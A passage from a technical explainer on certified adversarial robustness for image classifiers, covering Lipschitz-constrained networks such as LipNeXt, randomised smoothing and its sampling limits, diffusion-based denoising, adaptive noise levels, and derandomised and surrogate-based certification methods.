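| Almost-orthogonal layer | θD^(−1/2), where the diagonal matrix D holds the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ | Never lengthens a vector, but may shorten it |
| Block reflector | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, where θ has fewer columns than rows | Orthogonal (a reflection) |

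Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position. Cayley and block-reflector layers use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, make each matrix orthogonal, and transform the result back. This adds two Fourier transforms per layer and requires recomputing the weights from θ at every training step.

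### How LipNeXt works

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) introduced an architecture that avoids both of these drawbacks. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. The largest version has two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million.

LipNeXt has no separate θ. Its optimiser updates each orthogonal weight matrix X directly, multiplying it by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so X remains orthogonal. Subtracting a multiple of the gradient from X, as an ordinary step does, would generally destroy orthogonality.

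Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the series are accurate enough. If the square root of the sum of Δ's squared entries is below 0.05, the program uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. This can increase squared lengths by at most 0.05⁴/4, less than two parts in a million. The program adds one or two more terms for larger updates and computes the exact exponential for the largest.

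Small errors still accumulate over thousands of updates, so the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch (a full pass through the training data). For stability, it also goes back several steps at regular intervals and applies only half of their combined update. Dropping either measure reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3% or 72.4%.

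Spatial shifts replace convolutions. The network holds one number per channel at each image position. An orthogonal matrix first mixes the channels. The network then shifts one sixteenth of them up by one position, and the same share down, left and right, wrapping values around at the edges. The transpose of the matrix undoes the mixing. Every step preserves the Euclidean length of the activations. Certified accuracy in the same test fell to 53.6% without any shifts. It fell to 67.4% when all the channels moved, possibly because the network then lost information about where features had been.

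### Why a shift is the only option on one channel

Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with circular padding, where the image wraps round at its edges. A convolution of this kind that visits every position preserves all lengths if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

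Their proof uses Fourier transforms, but a shorter argument works for a one-dimensional image. A linear map that preserves lengths also keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. Two images that are each zero except at one pixel, in different places, are perpendicular. The convolution turns each into a copy of the kernel at that pixel's position, so copies at different positions must be perpendicular. If the kernel had several non-zero weights, two copies could overlap so that only the last non-zero weight of one met the first non-zero weight of the other. The product of these weights is not zero, so the copies would not be perpendicular.

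The argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide for a kernel of width k, because otherwise the copies can also overlap around the edge. The published theorem omits this condition, and without it there are exceptions, such as the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which preserves lengths on a ring of three pixels. Images are normally far wider than the kernels, so this hardly affects the design. The restriction to one channel matters more, because convolutions that mix channels, such as the Cayley and block-reflector layers, can be orthogonal without being shifts.

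### Activation and pooling

LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Taking absolute values never increases the difference between two numbers, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. Away from zero, the function only keeps or reverses signs, so small changes keep their full length, whereas a ReLU can shrink them. Hu and colleagues show that MinMax is equivalent to taking the absolute value of half the channels, with a rotation before and after. The two functions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at 36/255 of 73.2% for LipNeXt's function and 72.7% for MinMax.

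At the end, the network reduces each channel to its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This norm pooling never increases the distance between two inputs, and its output has the same Euclidean norm as its input. Averaging over N positions would shrink every change by a factor of at least √N, which would leave smaller margins.

### What happened as the network grew

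Hu and colleagues tested how the design scales on 400 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They varied the width (the number of channels) and the depth (the number of layers), first separately and then together at a fixed size of one billion parameters. The table shows some of their results, with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Experiment | Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
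|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying width | 32 | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| | 32 | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Varying depth | 8 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| | 64 | 2,048 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| | 128 | 2,048 | 47.5% | 26.8% |
| One billion parameters | 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| | 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| | 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

Each doubling of the width roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and added three to four percentage points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers. With one billion parameters, the balance between width and depth made little difference.

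These results are evidence that Lipschitz-certified networks can benefit from size, but they come from one dataset and one radius, and having fewer classes makes the task easier. On all of ImageNet, the network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 reached 21.1% certified accuracy. On smaller datasets, larger networks did not always have higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. When they added synthetic training images, the 256-million-parameter network reached 54.9% and one twice as large reached 55.8%.

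### Where the cost goes

Certifying an input takes one ordinary run of the network, called a forward pass. K is fixed after training, so the program only has to classify the input, subtract the second-highest score from the highest and divide. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second, more than 6,000 times faster than an earlier deterministic method.

The difficulty lies in designing and training the network, since every layer needs a known, small constant. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity can grow without limit. Researchers have built modified versions with a bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Training large networks also takes a lot of computation,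 even with LipNeXt's efficiency improvements. The two-billion-parameter version took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 processors.

The method also lowers clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter design on ImageNet for two radii. The network trained for radius 36/255 classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with only 41.0% for the one trained for radius 1. With K limited to 1, the scores cannot change steeply between similar images of different classes, so training for wide margins probably causes the network to misclassify some of the harder images.

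### One bound for all inputs or one for each

K has to hold for every input, even those that look nothing like a real photograph. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a ball around one input and may be much smaller. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron stays off within a distance of 0.7 of the input (0.2, 1.2), so the margin there is x1 + x2, which has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The margin is 1.4 at the input and can fall by at most 0.99 within this distance, so the local constant certifies a radius of 0.7. The global constant of 2.55 certifies only 0.55. But the program must compute a new local constant for every input.

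Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, a global constant can certify as many inputs as local constants can. For any finite set of inputs that local constants certify on some network, there is another function that gives these inputs the same classes and whose global constant certifies all of them. For two classes, they construct this function by giving every point in the input space the class of its nearest input in the set. The score is the point's distance to the boundary between the two classes, so it rises at the same rate everywhere. The proof does not show that training can find such a function, or that the function would classify new inputs well.

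In practice, training closed part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues' networks had certified accuracy about seven percentage points higher than an earlier method that used local constants. But the average local constant they could find was still 6% to 35% of the global bound, depending on the dataset, so many inputs may be more robust than their certificates guarantee. The global bound was also loose. They estimate that replacing it with the largest slope they found would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%, but that slope can't be used in a proof because it is only a lower bound on the true constant.

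### Abstaining near class boundaries

The same researchers built certification into the model's output by adding a score for abstaining. In a simple version, this score is the runner-up's score plus √2·K·ε, and the model abstains when it exceeds the highest class score. With class scores of 1.2 and 0.5 and K = 1, the abstention score is about 1.07 for ε = 0.4, so the model answers, and about 1.35 for ε = 0.6, so it abstains. Training counts every abstention as an error, which pushes the network towards wide margins and a small K. This training used at most 50% more memory than ordinary training.

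A model that outputs a class only when it can certify a radius of ε/2 is globally robust at ε, meaning that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes. If two such inputs did receive different classes, the point halfway between them would lie within ε/2 of each, so both certificates would cover it and the underlying network would have to assign it two classes.

This guarantee covers every pair of possible inputs, but it does not limit how often the model abstains, so a model that always abstained would satisfy it. An attacker may also push an input into the band where the model abstains, which denies the user an answer without producing a different class.

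## Statistical proof from noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing certifies an input using only the model's outputs on many noisy copies of it, so it can handle networks of any size or design. Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates, by contrast, depend on the details of every layer.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the original model, or base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g assigns to an input x the class that f is most likely to return on x plus random noise:

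g(x) = the class c for which the probability of f(x + noise) = c is highest.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate receives an independent random amount from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write pA for the probability of the most likely class, A, and pB for the probability of the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A on every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

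R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2.

The result still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so pB is at most 1 − pA. Using this as the upper bound gives the simpler formula

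R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.53 and the simpler one 0.42. Both formulas hold for any f, even one that is extremely sensitive to small changes or returns a different class on x itself.

### Why the vote cannot change quickly

Suppose there are only two classes and an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud, and those of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The base classifier returns A on a share pA of the first cloud. To prove robustness, we have to find the smallest share of the second cloud on which the classifier could return A, without knowing which class it returns at each point.

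The worst-case base classifier makes this share as small as possible. It can return B on only 1 − pA of the first cloud, so it does so where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. This relative density rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not change at right angles to it. The classifier therefore returns B on a half-space, which is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about distinguishing two probability distributions.

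The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, because that leaves a share pA of the first cloud on the near side. If the attacker moves the input a distance r towards the boundary, A's share becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.977, the boundary is at a distance of 1 from the input. Moving the input by 0.6 reduces A's share from 97.7% to about 79%, and moving it by 1 reduces it to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same pA gives A at least as large a share at the same distance, so A keeps its majority at every distance below σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, a second half-space bounds B's gain, which leads to the full formula.

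A second proof connects smoothing with Lipschitz certificates. Let p_c(x) be the probability that f returns class c on a noisy copy of x, and let h_c(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)). Cohen and colleagues note that h_c has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any f. An alteration of length r can therefore lower h_A by at most r and raise h_B by at most r. So h_B stays below h_A if r is less than (h_A − h_B)/2, which is the same radius as in the first proof.

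### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues call their radius R tight because, for any alteration longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed prediction the alteration changes. No method that uses only these two probabilities can therefore certify a larger radius. A given smoothed classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees.

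They prove this last point with a base classifier on a line. Suppose it returns "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else, and σ = 1. At zero, about 54% of noisy copies give "yes", so the certified radius is only about 0.1. Moving away from zero in either direction makes "yes" more likely, so the smoothed classifier returns "yes" everywhere and no attack can change its answer. By contrast, if a flat boundary separates two classes, smoothing does not change the classifier and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

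### The earlier bound from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave a weaker certificate for smoothing before this theorem. It derived its bound from differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people in a database. A randomised computation meets this standard if changing one record can only slightly alter the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, added noise inside the network, and averaged the class scores over repeated runs.

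Suppose an allowed alteration can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^s and then add at most t. Lecuyer and colleagues prove that the prediction is constant if

(average score of the top class) > e^(2s)·(average score of the runner-up) + (1 + e^s)·t.

With s = 0.5 and a negligible t, the top class needs an average score about 2.7 times that of the runner-up. The method produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but Cohen and colleagues later obtained much larger radii for the same noise. Their proof uses the exact shape of the Gaussian distribution. The privacy condition instead limits the change in every possible result, which is more than a majority vote requires.

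### The certification algorithm

Nobody can compute pA exactly for an ordinary neural network, although some specially designed kinds of noise make sampling unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on the probability of that class which is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
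4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of pA for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is exactly α. If the true pA were lower, a count that high would be even less likely.

The second sample has to be fresh because the class that wins a vote tends to have a larger share of that sample than its true share. Suppose two classes each have a true share of 50%. If the same sample both selected the class and measured its share, either class could produce a misleading majority, which would double the chance of an error. With separate samples, if step 1 selects a class that is not the most likely one, that class has a true share of at most 1/2, so step 4 abstains with probability at least 1 − α.

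Suppose the classifier assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies to the selected class, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.145. Using the observed share directly would give 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%. Making α ten times smaller reduces the radius only to about 1.141, which illustrates why Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depends little on α.

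### The ceiling set by the number of samples

A finite sample cannot show that pA equals 1, even if every vote agrees. With n unanimous votes, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
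| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The ceiling causes sudden drops in published results. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, certified accuracy was 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. The ceiling was about 1.9, so the zero results from the number of noisy copies and is not evidence that attacks of length 2 would succeed.

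### What α covers

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, which uses the exact probabilities that infinitely many noisy copies would give. With probability at least 1 − α, the certifier either abstains or returns a class that g predicts everywhere within the stated radius.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f or the result of any particular finite vote. A system in use therefore has to estimate g's prediction, and Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure for this. It runs f on a smaller number of noisy copies, such as 100, and compares the two highest counts. If the lead could easily be due to chance, the procedure abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. For example, if α = 0.001 and 100 votes are split between two classes, the procedure abstains unless the leading class has at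 least 67 votes.

The system can therefore return a wrong class on an altered input within the certified radius either because the certificate was false or because the certificate was true but the later vote was misleading. If both procedures use the same α, the probability of at least one of these errors is at most 2α for one certificate and one prediction. Classifying the input repeatedly doesn't change whether the certificate is true, but each new vote may be misleading. Even if the certificate is true, an attacker who submits an altered input a thousand times at α = 0.001 may get up to one wrong answer on average.

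An attacker may also be able to make the system abstain. In the example with radius 1.145, an alteration of length 1.1 could reduce the top class's share to about 54%. The certificate would still be true, but a system using 100 copies for the vote would almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. By the half-space argument, the share in this example stays at or above 75% within a distance of about 0.81. Abstentions are less common on unaltered images. In one ImageNet test, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

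False certificates are probably rarer than the ten in 10,000 images that α = 0.001 allows on average. If sampling error makes the estimate of pA too high, the returned radius is unproven, but it is wrong only if the base classifier is also close to the worst case.

Cohen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the true certified accuracy of a test set. If the certifier certifies the correct class for 61% of 10,000 images at some radius, their formula gives a true certified accuracy of at least 60.8% with 99% confidence.

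### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy copies well. An ordinarily trained network usually does not, because its training images contained no such noise and the noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical length of about 14, while the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 copies is 0.95.

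Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in training the base classifier on noisy images. They added Gaussian noise with the same σ to each training image, kept its label and minimised the usual classification loss. This approximately maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of a correct vote. The approach requires a specially trained network, normally a separate one for each noise level.

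### Denoising with a diffusion model

A denoiser in front of the classifier makes it possible to use a network trained only on clean images. Salman and colleagues introduced this approach in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), training their own denoisers for the purpose. The base classifier f is then the whole combination:

f(x + noise) = classifier(denoiser(x + noise)).

The smoothing theorem holds for any f, so the certificate does not require proof that the denoiser works. A poor denoiser lowers pA and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

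*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. During training, they receive images with different amounts of added noise and learn to predict the clean originals.

The two methods describe noise differently. Smoothing uses x + σ·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise, while a diffusion model expects √a·x + √(1 − a)·z, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. Multiplying the first expression by √a gives the second if

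σ² = (1 − a)/a.

Carlini and colleagues solve this for a and choose the matching step of the diffusion model. For example, σ = 0.5 for colour values between 0 and 1 becomes σ = 1 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so a is 0.5. For each noisy copy, the program multiplies the colour values by √a, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. It then counts the votes as before.

Diffusion models normally generate an image over hundreds of steps, but here the denoiser runs only once. Each step of the normal procedure adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original. Carlini and colleagues found that multi-step generation produced sharper images but often invented details that misled the classifier, while a single step produced blurrier but more faithful images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also reports that errors accumulate over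 the steps. *DiffSmooth* (2023) proves that, under mild conditions, a single step approximates the original image.

Several steps can work better than one if the method adds no fresh noise between them. When Carlini and colleagues tried such a method on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, one classifier's accuracy on denoised images rose from 35.8% to 53.8%. But the method ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, which is a lot of computation when each certificate requires thousands of copies.

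Training diffusion models on a wide range of noise levels also helped. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range that diffusion models normally use, then tested both at σ = 0.5. An unmodified classifier recognised 60.1% of the images from the first denoiser and 72.3% of those from the second.

Denoised images still differ from clean ones, so training the classifier further on denoised images can recover some accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this fine-tuning raised one network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise levels the denoiser sometimes fills in features of the wrong class, which the classifier then recognises.

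### The trade-off set by σ

The certified radius is proportional to σ if pA stays the same, but more noise makes images harder to classify, which lowers pA. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results with 10,000 noisy copies show both effects. The second column gives the sampling ceiling, and the others give accuracies.

| σ | Largest possible radius | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
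|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The smallest σ does best at small radii but cannot certify large ones. The largest σ can certify a radius of 3, but clean accuracy falls by more than 20 percentage points.

Strong noise can also stop the smoothed classifier from ever predicting some classes. In the example on a line, the base classifier returns "no" between −0.61 and 0.61, but the smoothed classifier never does, because too many noisy copies fall outside the interval. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, describe this as a fairness problem. As σ grows, the smoothed classifier assigns more of a compact class region to the surrounding classes.

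How much noise an image tolerates depends partly on its resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that works on small images at σ = 0.25 can therefore handle images of twice the width and height at σ = 0.5, which doubles the certified radius. The gain is smaller than it looks, because changing every pixel by a given amount also makes an alteration twice as long at the higher resolution.

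### Why the noise level cannot vary freely

The best σ differs from image to image. Suppose the classifier assigns the same class to 99.9% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are then about 0.77, 0.82 and 0.52, so σ = 0.5 is the best of the three for this image. An image that the classifier still recognises under heavy noise would get a larger radius with σ = 1.

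Choosing the best σ separately for each input is not safe on its own, because an attacker's change to the input could also change σ. The smoothing theorem applies only when x and x + δ use the same noise level. Súkeník and colleagues showed that earlier methods for varying the noise lacked valid guarantees for this reason.

The problem is severe for images because Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost fixed length. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, rarely more than 1 away from that, while noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. The two sets of noisy copies hardly overlap, so a base classifier could return A on almost all of one and B on almost all of the other. The votes at one noise level therefore give almost no information about the votes at the other.

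Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the noise levels of two inputs must be. If pA is 0.999 on CIFAR-10, the certifier cannot cover any neighbouring input whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original σ. For ImageNet, the threshold is 99.4%. These limits apply even when the two inputs are almost identical, and the noise levels must be closer still when the inputs are further apart.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

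*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by certifying the choice of noise level as well as the class. A first smoothed classifier selects a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This classifier always uses the same noise level, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius within which its choice is constant. A second smoothed classifier then uses the selected level to predict the class and certifies its own radius. The overall certified radius is the smaller of the two.

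Suppose the first stage certifies the choice σ = 0.5 within a distance of 0.9 from the input, and the second certifies the class "ship" within 1.145 at that noise level. The classifier then uses σ = 0.5 and returns "ship" for every input within 0.9. An alteration of length 1 might switch the noise to σ = 0.25, for which the second certificate does not hold, so the final radius is 0.9.

Either stage can fail because of an unlucky sample. If the first certificate is false with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, the probability that at least one is false is at most α + β. This holds even if the failures are related, for instance because both stages use the same random numbers. Sun and colleagues allow 0.0005 for each stage, for a total of 0.001. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 1, the stricter limit reduces the radius only from 2.2900 to 2.2877, provided the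 first stage's radius is large enough.

Sun and colleagues say that they avoid the limit found by Súkeník and colleagues by using the Lipschitz proof of the smoothing theorem instead of the worst-case classifier. Requiring the noise to be constant nearby seems to matter more than the choice of proof. The earlier limit concerns inputs with different noise levels, and Súkeník and colleagues note that the worst case is the ordinary half-space when the levels are equal. Sun and colleagues never need to compare different levels inside the final radius, and the first stage can change the noise arbitrarily abruptly outside it because the certificate doesn't cover that region. Sun and colleagues also formalised their theoretical results in Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically.

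To train the first stage, Sun and colleagues estimate each training image's certified radius at every noise level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. They give each level a target weight proportional to e^(radius). If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a weight of about 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets about 36%, because choosing the wrong level would reduce the radius by only 0.1. Another term in the training loss rewards consistent choices across noisy copies, which increases the first stage's radius.

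The method widens the range of radii a single system can certify, but it does not match the best fixed noise level at each radius. In a CIFAR-10 test with an unmodified denoiser and classifier, it certified 3.5% of images at radius 2, where a fixed σ of 0.5 could certify none. At every reported radius from 0.5 to 1.5, however, the fixed level certified more images (49.5% against 41.3% at radius 0.5). A poor choice of noise lowers the second stage's radius and an uncertain choice lowers the first stage's, so either can reduce the final result.

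## Guarantees between deterministic and randomised

Smoothing classifies an input by a vote over altered copies of it. The word "randomised" refers only to estimating that vote from a sample. If there are few enough possible copies, a program can count every vote, which makes the certificate as exact as one from bound propagation. Other methods keep the usual Gaussian noise and avoid most of the sampling, but their guarantees are weaker.

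### Counting every vote

Gaussian noise takes infinitely many values, so nobody can count all the votes. Even with only two possible noise values per coordinate, a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3072 noisy copies if each coordinate varied independently. Derandomised smoothing instead uses altered copies that a single number can index. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced it in 2020 as a defence against patch attacks, in which the attacker may replace a small square anywhere in the image with any content.

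For an image 32 pixels wide, the classifier votes on 32 copies. Each copy shows one vertical band four pixels wide and hides everything else. The band starts at a different column in each copy, wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands, so it can affect only those 8 votes. The other 24 copies are identical with and without the patch, so their votes cannot change.

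The patch can change at most eight votes, and each change can move a vote from the leading class to a rival, so the lead can shrink by at most 16. If "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 7, the lead is 18 and the certificate holds, because "cat" still wins by 17 to 15 at worst. With 23 votes to 9, the lead is 14 and the method cannot certify the image.

The proof covers every patch of this size at every position and does not depend on how the network processes a band. It involves no α, and the system's prediction is also exact because it counts the same 32 votes. Each prediction takes 32 runs of the network, on images with most of their content missing. Wider bands would give the network more of the image, but more of them would overlap the patch. With bands 12 pixels wide, the patch could change 16 votes, so the lead would have to exceed 32, which is impossible with 32 votes.

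### The ℓ1 case

In 2021, Levine and Feizi applied the same idea to ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Their method divides the brightness scale into wide bins and gives the classifier only the bin that each colour value falls into. The bin boundaries differ between copies.

Suppose the bins are 100 brightness steps wide. The cuts can then be in 100 different positions, which gives 100 copies. If the attacker changes one colour value by d steps, it moves to a different bin only in the copies where a cut lies between the old value and the new one. There are at most d such copies. If the attacker changes several values by a total of T steps, at most T copies change. This argument doesn't require the cuts for different pixels to be independent, so one number can determine all of them. (A fixed shift for each pixel, chosen in advance, varies the cuts across the image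 without adding copies.)

With 75 votes to 25, the lead is 50. Each changed copy reduces it by at most 2, so the prediction is constant for every total change of up to 24 steps, which is a small radius. Bins 1,000 steps wide would give 1,000 copies, and the same three-to-one split would certify a total of 249 steps. But the brightness scale has only 256 levels, so about three quarters of these copies would reveal nothing about any given colour value. The count relies on the altered image still having whole-number brightness levels, as any 8-bit image file does.

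### Replacing the noisy runs with a formula

For Gaussian noise, some researchers have tried to calculate the vote instead of sampling it. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean input and compute how its internal features respond to very small changes.
2. Assume that this response stays linear for larger changes. Gaussian noise in the input then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, whose average and spread follow from a formula. The formula also allows for uncertainty in the weights of the last layer.
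3. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of class probabilities that add up to 1 and is quick to sample from.
4. Draw, for example, 100,000 lists, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound. Use this bound as pA in the usual radius formula.

The lower bound in step 4 allows for unlucky draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error from step 3 when the spread of the scores is small, but the limit contains an unspecified constant and the radius calculation does not include it. They prove no limit on the error from step 2, which can be large because smoothing noise is far larger than the very small changes for which a linear response is accurate.

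This can go wrong in the previous section's example on a line, where the base classifier returns "no" near zero but the smoothed classifier returns "yes" everywhere. If the score for "no" is 0.61² − x², its slope at x = 0 is zero, so a linear calculation there predicts that noise never changes the answer. It would certify "no" at x = 0, although the smoothed classifier returns "yes" there.

The published results suggest that this happens on real networks too. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues tested networks trained without noise. Ordinary sampling certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, about the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. Their method certified 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1, where ordinary sampling certified none. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 noisy copies measures the vote quite precisely, and it showed that the correct class rarely had a majority. If both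 methods used the same network, most of the calculated lower bounds on pA must be false, although Lin and colleagues present the results as an improvement in robustness.

The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the real vote. Lin and colleagues describe their certificates as statistically sound, but their method does not provide this bound. It gives a fast estimate of the radius, with no known limit on the error. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, certifying an image with one network took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9.

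### Predicting the vote with a second network

A surrogate network can learn to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) also measures how wrong these predictions tend to be, which gives its certificates a statistical guarantee.

They run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class. They then take a copy of the base classifier and retrain its last part to predict these shares in a single run. On a separate set of calibration images, they subtract a sampled lower bound on the true share of the predicted class from the surrogate's prediction. The difference is a measure of how far the surrogate overestimates. Finally, they choose an offset δ that is at least as large as most of these differences. If the surrogate predicts a top share of q for a new image, the certified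 radius is

σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

Suppose there are 999 calibration images and δ is the 751st smallest difference. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its difference is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that δ is at least as large as the new image's difference is therefore at least 75.1%. Allowing 0.1 percentage points for errors in the sampled lower bounds leaves at least 75%.

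Park and colleagues use this level in their main results, so the calculated share may be too high for up to a quarter of future images on average. At this level, the surrogate certified 70.26% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0, compared with 70.88% for sampling with 10,000 noisy copies. It was within 0.84 percentage points of sampling on all four datasets. Preparing the surrogate took about as much computation as certifying 50,000 CIFAR-10 images by sampling, so the method saves computation only for systems that certify more images than that.

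For a fair comparison, Park and colleagues also set α to 25% for ordinary sampling, but the two allowances are not equivalent. A stricter α shrinks a sampled radius only slightly, but the surrogate then needs a larger δ to cover its worst overestimates. The surrogate also produces the same overestimate every time for the same image, whereas drawing a new sample would probably correct an overestimate from an unlucky one.

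The guarantee that the class stays the same throughout the ball also covers only the smoothed classifier. A system that uses only the surrogate returns the surrogate's answer. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, and the proof does not rule out that a small alteration changes its prediction. The 75% does not apply to an altered image either, because that image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images.

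### Conformal risk control

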